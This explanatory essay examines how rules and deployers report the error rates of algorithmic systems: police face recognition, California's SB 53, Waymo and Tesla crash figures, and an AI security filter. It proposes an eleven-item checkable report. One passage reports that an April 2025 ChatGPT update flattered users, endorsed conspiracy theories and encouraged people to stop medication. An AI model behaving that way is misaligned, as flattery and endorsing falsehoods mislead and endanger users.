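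British government departments must publish a record of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The template for these records covers performance, with precision and recall as suggested measures. But the requirement is government policy rather than statute, carries no fine for ignoring it, and doesn't apply to local police forces. By January 2025, nearly a year after the standard became mandatory, departments had published only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

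The Home Office consulted from December 2025 to February 2026 on a law that would govern police facial recognition and create a new regulator. The proposal does not yet bind anyone, so London's detailed deployment log depends largely on the police force's willingness to keep publishing it.

### California's law on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger.

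The law sensibly lets a company redact trade secrets or details that would endanger the public, but requires it to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of revenue for a company above the threshold, so embarrassment may deter companies more.

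SB 53 doesn't require error rates, so a developer can summarise its risk assessment without disclosing how many dangerous requests its filters miss or what share of traffic they examine. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters would probably not count as a critical incident, because the law defines those mainly by serious harm, stolen models or loss of control. From January 2027 the emergency office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of incident reports, which will at least provide an official count.

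### Which figures each rule demands

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Figures required | Who checks | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US false advertising law | In force | None, but any claim needs evidence | FTC | An order, with penalties for breaking it |
| Texas settlement with Pieces | Until 2029 | None, but must explain any accuracy measure it advertises | Texas attorney general, or an auditor the company hires | Court action |
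| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Counts of decisions and appeals, error rate, misses | Commission or national regulators; yearly audits of the largest platforms | Fines up to 6% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, live police use | In force | Count of authorisation decisions and their results | National regulators and Commission | Fines for illegal use, if the country fines public bodies |
| EU AI Act, police searches of recorded images | Due December 2027 under the omnibus | Yearly report on use, no listed figures | National regulators | Fines, on the same condition |
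| US federal memorandum | Testing and monitoring due since April 2026 | Public list of uses; test results stay internal | The agency itself and OMB | Agency must stop using the system, unless it grants a waiver |
| California SB 53 | In force | Risk summaries and incident reports, no error rates | State attorney general and emergency office | Up to $1 million per violation |
| UK transparency records | Government policy | Performance measures, with precision and recall as suggestions | Central government | No fine |
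| UK facial recognition law | Proposal | Undecided | Possibly a new regulator | Undecided |

Only the Digital Services Act clearly requires a published estimate of misses, and platforms can calculate it in ways that make it nearly meaningless. None of these rules requires a deployer to publish how many faces or posts its system examined, so readers can't turn even a correct count of police authorisations or removed posts into a rate.

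None of them requires a public comparison with what would have happened without the system, either. The US memorandum comes closest, because it requires an agency's impact assessment to describe the expected benefit. But the agency can support that claim with a qualitative argument instead of a measurement, and doesn't have to publish the assessment.

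## What should a checkable report contain?

None of these laws requires everything an outsider would need to check a claim, but people in two fields already publish much of it. Medical researchers report a diagnostic test's errors in detail, and the driverless taxi company Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

### How medicine reports a diagnostic test

Researchers evaluate a new scan or blood test by comparing its results with a *reference standard*, the best available way to find out who is ill, such as a biopsy. STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies), first published in 2003, is a checklist of what a paper about such a comparison should contain. An AI version followed in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. The 2021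 plan for it, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, argued that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had appeared without AI-specific guidelines, which made studies hard to judge or compare.

The AI version has 40 items, 14 of them new and four revised. *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist* paraphrases all 40. Reporting several of these items would have filled gaps in the police and security figures above.

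| STARD-AI item | What the equivalent would show for an alert system |
|---|---|
| Flow of participants, as a diagram | What happened to every alert, including those with no stated outcome |
| Test results cross-tabulated against the reference standard | False alerts and misses side by side |
| Accuracy with confidence intervals | How much a small sample can support |
| Handling of unclear results and missing data | Whether an unconfirmed alert counts as correct |
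| Cut-offs, and whether researchers chose them beforehand | The threshold, and whether anyone adjusted it after seeing the results |
| Whether those applying the reference standard knew the test result | Whether the person judging an alert already knew what the system had decided |
| Errors, bias and fairness (new for AI) | Which groups the mistakes fall on |
| Whether the AI's outputs are stored and open to audit (new for AI) | Whether an outsider can check old cases |

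How researchers count unclear results can change a figure a lot. Suppose 100 people have a disease, and a scan flags 72 of them, clears 8 and is unreadable for 20. Recall is 90% if the researchers leave out the unreadable scans (72 of 80), but 72% if they count them as missed cases (72 of 100).

The checklist works outside medicine too. AUDIT-AI, a study of software that is supposed to detect AI-written text, applies nearly every item and marks only a few as clinical, such as injuries from the test. For the item on how developers trained and tested the software, it can report only that the vendors don't disclose this.

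STARD's effect on published papers is less clear. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022) cites evidence that reporting guidelines in general can make papers more complete, especially when researchers know about them. STARD's AI version is probably too recent to have had much effect.

STARD covers accuracy, but an accurate test can still be useless if doctors would have found the disease anyway. To show a benefit, researchers have to compare outcomes with and without the test.

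### Crashes per million miles

Waymo reports that its taxis drove 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. For each type of crash, it divides the number of crashes by the miles driven and compares the result with a benchmark for human drivers.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Fewer crashes than at the benchmark rate |
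|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |

Waymo builds the benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates.
2. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, which excludes freeways.
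3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most.
4. For the injury figure, it adds crashes that nobody reported to the police, which the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, puts at 32% of injury crashes.

The fourth step slightly favours Waymo. Without it, the injury benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The choice of city matters more. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in Phoenix is 71% below the local benchmark, but it would be 92% below San Francisco's.

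The unit used for counting also matters. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts how many of its vehicles are in crashes, so it has to count human-driven vehicles the same way. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human *crashes* would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

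Outsiders can check most of this. Waymo publishes its mileage, the federal report number of each crash and the data behind the weighting. It also published a benchmark for fatal crashes before driving enough miles to use it. Setting the benchmark early makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison later.

The serious injury figure is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark implies. The 95% range for the count of three goes up to about nine, which would still be an 85% reduction.

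The average human driver may not be the right comparison. The average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, and Waymo can't adjust for time of day. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who thinks we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an "equivalent" human one. The age of the cars probably explains little of Waymo's lower injury rate. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. But Waymo says there is no public data for comparing its cars with taxis or ride-hailing drivers. The evidence is strong that Waymo injures fewer people per mile than local drivers as a whole, but it is less certain how Waymo compares with a sober professional driver.

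### Tesla's ten times, three times and 1.8 times

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes under a human driver's supervision. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said that a car using it was ten times safer. Carrier Management (2026), which reprinted a Reuters investigation, explains that Tesla counted its own cars' crashes only if an airbag deployed, but counted other vehicles' crashes if a vehicle was towed away. Many crashes that require a tow truck are too mild to set off an airbag. When a University of Michigan researcher counted only airbag crashes for both groups, the advantage fell from ten times to about three.

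Even then, the comparison is between Teslas that average about four years old and a national fleet that averages almost 13. Newer cars of most makes have features such as automatic emergency braking.

Tesla defends the tow-truck data as the closest match in severity among the federal sources it considered. It also argues that the "most direct and statistically valid" comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves. This is reasonable, because the cars and sensors are much more alike, but FSD's advantage is much smaller in that comparison. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, compares Tesla's November 2025 figures of 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD and 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, a ratio of 1.8.

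The remaining difference may have little to do with the software. Drivers choose when to switch it on and may avoid it in difficult traffic. Tesla reports highways and other roads separately, which helps, but drivers can still pick the easier miles within each category. Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on within the previous five seconds, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over because the car is heading into danger and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla doesn't count the crash.

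These figures have reached customers, and *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla also presented them to the authorities in Sweden and the Netherlands. American regulators can't easily produce better figures. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators complain that NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their automated cars drive, so its crash reports lack a denominator.

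Tesla's critics make similar mistakes. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, and concluded that the robotaxis were at least four times worse than human drivers. But 14 crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. The mileage estimate is also based on paid miles, which presumably omit driving between passengers. Most importantly, robotaxi companies have to report very minor contact, while NHTSA estimates that people don't report 60% of crashes that cause only property damage. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Tesla's robotaxis may well be worse than human drivers, but this comparison can't show by how much.

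*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) argues that FSD itself is getting worse, because Tesla's miles per collision have fallen. The same post reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. If collisions per mile are three times as common off highways, as they are in Tesla's US average, that shift would raise the overall collision rate by about 7% with no change in the software.

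### The wrong denominator

All of these claims have a denominator, but most are still misleading. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisations often collect data to monitor a system or obey a rule, then use it to compare systems, even though the data can't support that comparison.

The main example is California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing driverless cars have had to state how many miles they tested and how often a car stopped driving itself. Anyone can divide one number by the other and rank the companies. But a company that tests on quiet suburban roads will tend to rank higher than one that tests downtown, and a company that tells its test drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will rank lower than a reckless one.

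Lin and colleagues describe five ways in which data can fail to match a claim. The examples on the right come from earlier cases.

| Mismatch | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The count measures something other than the claim | Alerts that nobody disputed, presented as accuracy |
| Exposure | The denominator doesn't count opportunities for the event | Arrests per face scanned, when few of the faces belonged to wanted people |
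| Domain | The conditions differ | Results from Deptford applied to Leicester Square |
| Capture | The two sides record events differently | Tesla's airbag crashes and everyone else's tow-truck crashes |
| Governance | The organisation with the data also chooses the comparison | Flock's survey of its own customers |

An exposure mismatch, in which the denominator includes cases that could not have produced a success, is the easiest kind to miss. A police face-recognition camera can lead to an arrest only when a wanted person walks past, so arrests per million faces scanned depend mostly on who is in the crowd. Moving the camera to a quieter street with more wanted people would raise the figure even if the camera were no more accurate.

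Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator first writes down the claim and then specifies the outcome, denominator, conditions, recording method and comparison needed to support it. They have not tested the idea, but they make a good case for writing the contract before deployment, because nobody can go back and record the miles or misses of a system that has already run for a year. They also accept that the operator will often have to do the analysis, since nobody else has the data. Waymo's study, for example, was possible only because Waymo knew its own mileage.

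### The minimum report

A deployer that wants outsiders to be able to check its results should publish eleven things.

1. The unit counted, and the rule for deciding when two events count as one. A single campaign can produce thousands of blocks, so the report should give the totals before and after merging duplicates.

2. The total examined, for the same period, places and equipment as the successes. In Los Angeles, the plates read and the alerts came from different sets of cameras, so nobody could calculate an alert rate.

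3. The stage counts, from everything examined to the final outcome, with a stated reason for every case that drops out. The arithmetic should balance at each stage:

   cases entering = cases moving on + cases dropping out

   Western Australia's police published most of these counts, which is how readers can tell that some alerts have no stated outcome.

4. Precision, with a range. Checking a random sample of *n* alerts is enough. If a share *p* of them is correct, the 95% range is roughly

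   *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This fails when there are few or no errors. In that case, the rule of three used for Sussex Police gives the upper limit on the error rate.

5. Recall, and how the deployer estimated it. The method needs describing because two tests of the same software in Essex gave 51% and 89%. If the deployer planted known cases, readers need to know how closely those resembled real ones.

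6. The threshold, and the date of every change to it. A change affects both false alerts and misses, so the deployer should report results before and after it separately.

7. Unresolved cases, as a category of their own. With *C* correct alerts, *F* false ones and *U* unresolved, precision lies between

   *C* / (*C* + *F* + *U*) and (*C* + *U*) / (*C* + *F* + *U*)

   A wide gap shows that the records can't support a precise claim.

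8. Harm and staff time per success. If the deployer acts on every alert, then

   wrongful actions per success = (1 − precision) / precision

At 90% precision, there is one wrongful action for every nine successes, and at 10% there are nine for every success. The effect of each wrongful action on the person also matters, since a two-minute chat is very different from a drawn gun. To calculate staff time per success, the deployer should divide the hours spent on all alerts by the number of successes, because false alerts take time too.

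9. Results by affected group. For each group, the false positive rate is

   harmless members wrongly flagged / harmless members examined

   London's police disclosed how many of the people they wrongly flagged were Black, but not how many of the people scanned were.

10. The comparison, fixed in advance. The deployer should announce the outcome, the period and the comparison group before seeing any results. Afterwards it is too easy to find a flattering one. Croydon's fall in crime was 7.6 points better than London's and 2.1 points worse than Enfield's.

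11. Who verified the data, what they checked, and whether the deployer could edit or veto their findings. ShotSpotter's auditors checked that the company had added up its records correctly, not whether the alerts were gunfire.

The stage counts and the sample of alerts reveal the most for the effort they take. Without the comparison, a deployer can still report what its system did, but it shouldn't claim that the system caused a fall in crime or prevented an attack.

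### What a small deployer can skip

A shop that uses a camera to recognise known shoplifters might get 30 alerts a month, few enough to check them all. It doesn't need a statistician to report the results, because the unit, the total, the stage counts, the threshold and the unresolved cases should all come from the system's log and a short note by whoever responded to each alert.

The shop can skip its own test of recall. If it planted ten known faces and the camera recognised seven, the 95% range for recall would run from about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to be much use. The vendor is much better placed to run one large test for all its customers. The shop can cite that test, as long as it uses the same threshold and says it has not measured recall itself.

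The shop can also skip the breakdown by group, because a handful of errors would reveal little and might identify someone. It should still record the errors so that the vendor can pool results from hundreds of shops. It also doesn't need a comparison group or an outside auditor, as long as it doesn't claim to have reduced theft and keeps its records in case somebody complains.

How much a deployer can skip should depend on the harm it could cause as well as its size. A village police force may also have only 30 alerts a month, but it can arrest people. It should follow up every wrong stop and have someone outside the force check the records.

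### Reports from the people affected

A deployer's records often stop when an alert closes, but the people it affected may know what happened next. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that anyone a system affects should be able to report a problem, and that someone should analyse the reports together to find patterns.

Such reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not caught this beforehand, and withdrew the update about a week later. But Dai and colleagues point out that this problem was unusually easy to turn into a popular post. Complaints about a fault that affects a few hundred loan applicants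 probably won't spread the same way.

Analysing reports together also shows who is at risk. Doctors first noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of reports to the American vaccine reporting system helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. By contrast, the US consumer finance agency passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action that came from patterns in the complaints.

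Reports are one-sided, though. Hardly anyone writes in to say that a system worked, and people can't report a mistake they never notice. Some groups are also much more likely to complain than others:

| | Customers wrongly blocked | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Individuals | 300 | 5% | 15 |

Judging by complaints alone, the companies seem to have the larger problem, though three times as many individuals lost access.

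Neither critics nor deployers should treat a count of complaints as an error rate, and the same applies to appeals against account bans. A deployer can get a better estimate by contacting a random sample of the people its system flagged and asking what happened to them. Complaints are still worth reading because they can help the deployer decide what to ask.

### "Blocked 40,000 attacks"

Suppose a company announces that its new AI filter "blocked 40,000 attacks" in three months. Its internal records contain more:

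- The filter examined 500 million events.
- Analysts grouped the blocked events into 1,300 distinct campaigns.
- Staff checked a random sample of 400 blocks, and 60 turned out to be legitimate traffic.
- Testers planted 200 attacks, and the filter stopped 130.
- The old filter would have made 36,500 of the same blocks.

These are enough to calculate most of what a reader needs.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% range |
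|---|---|---|
| Share of events blocked | 1 in 12,500 | |
| Blocks per campaign | about 31 | |
| Precision (340 of 400) | 85% | 81% to 88% |
| Legitimate events blocked | about 6,000 | 4,700 to 7,500 |
| Recall on planted attacks (130 of 200) | 65% | 58% to 71% |
| Blocks the old filter would not have made | 3,500 | |

The company could truthfully advertise that its filter lets through more than 99.99% of legitimate traffic, since it wrongly blocked only 6,000 of 500 million events. But roughly one block in seven was a mistake, and each mistake could have stopped a customer from placing an order.

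The precision figure assumes that staff reached a verdict on all 400 blocks. If they had been unsure about 20 of the 340 they counted as attacks, precision could be as low as 80%.

We can't use the 65% to estimate how many malicious events got through, because a planted attack is more like a campaign than a single event. If the 1,300 campaigns were all real, and the planted attacks were as hard to stop as real ones, the filter would have missed about 700 of roughly 2,000 campaigns. Both assumptions are doubtful. Some of the 1,300 are probably legitimate traffic that analysts grouped by mistake.

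The new filter's contribution is the hardest to judge. It made 3,500 blocks, less than 9% of the total, that the old one would not have made. If 85% of those were correct, it stopped about 3,000 more malicious events. But the extra blocks may be less accurate than the rest. There were about 6,000 mistakes overall, so all 3,500 could in principle be legitimate traffic. A random sample of 400 blocks would include only about 35 of the extra ones, too few to estimate their accuracy well.

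The records show how many of the new filter's blocks the old one would also have made, but they don't show which events the old one would have blocked and the new one let through. If the old filter would have caught 5,000 malicious events that the new one missed, the new one is worse. The company could find out by running both filters on the same traffic, checking a few hundred events that only the old filter blocked and a few hundred that only the new one blocked, and testing the old filter on the same 200 planted attacks.

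Until then, an honest version of the announcement would be:

> In three months, the new filter examined 500 million events and blocked 40,000 of them, which analysts grouped into 1,300 campaigns. Staff checked 400 blocks at random and found that 60 had stopped legitimate traffic. This suggests that about 34,000 of the blocks were correct and about 6,000 were mistakes (95% range 4,700 to 7,500). In a separate test, the filter stopped 130 of 200 planted attacks, or 65% (95% range 58% to 71%). It may do better or worse against real attackers. The old filter would have blocked 36,500 of the same 40,000 events. The company does not yet know how many of the other 3,500 blocks were correct, or how many attacks the old filter would have caught that the new one missed. It has not yet published the filter's threshold, measured the staff time involved or worked out which customers the mistakes affected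 most. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures.

If the company needs a headline, "Filter blocks 40,000 events, about 85% of them malicious" is short and accurate.
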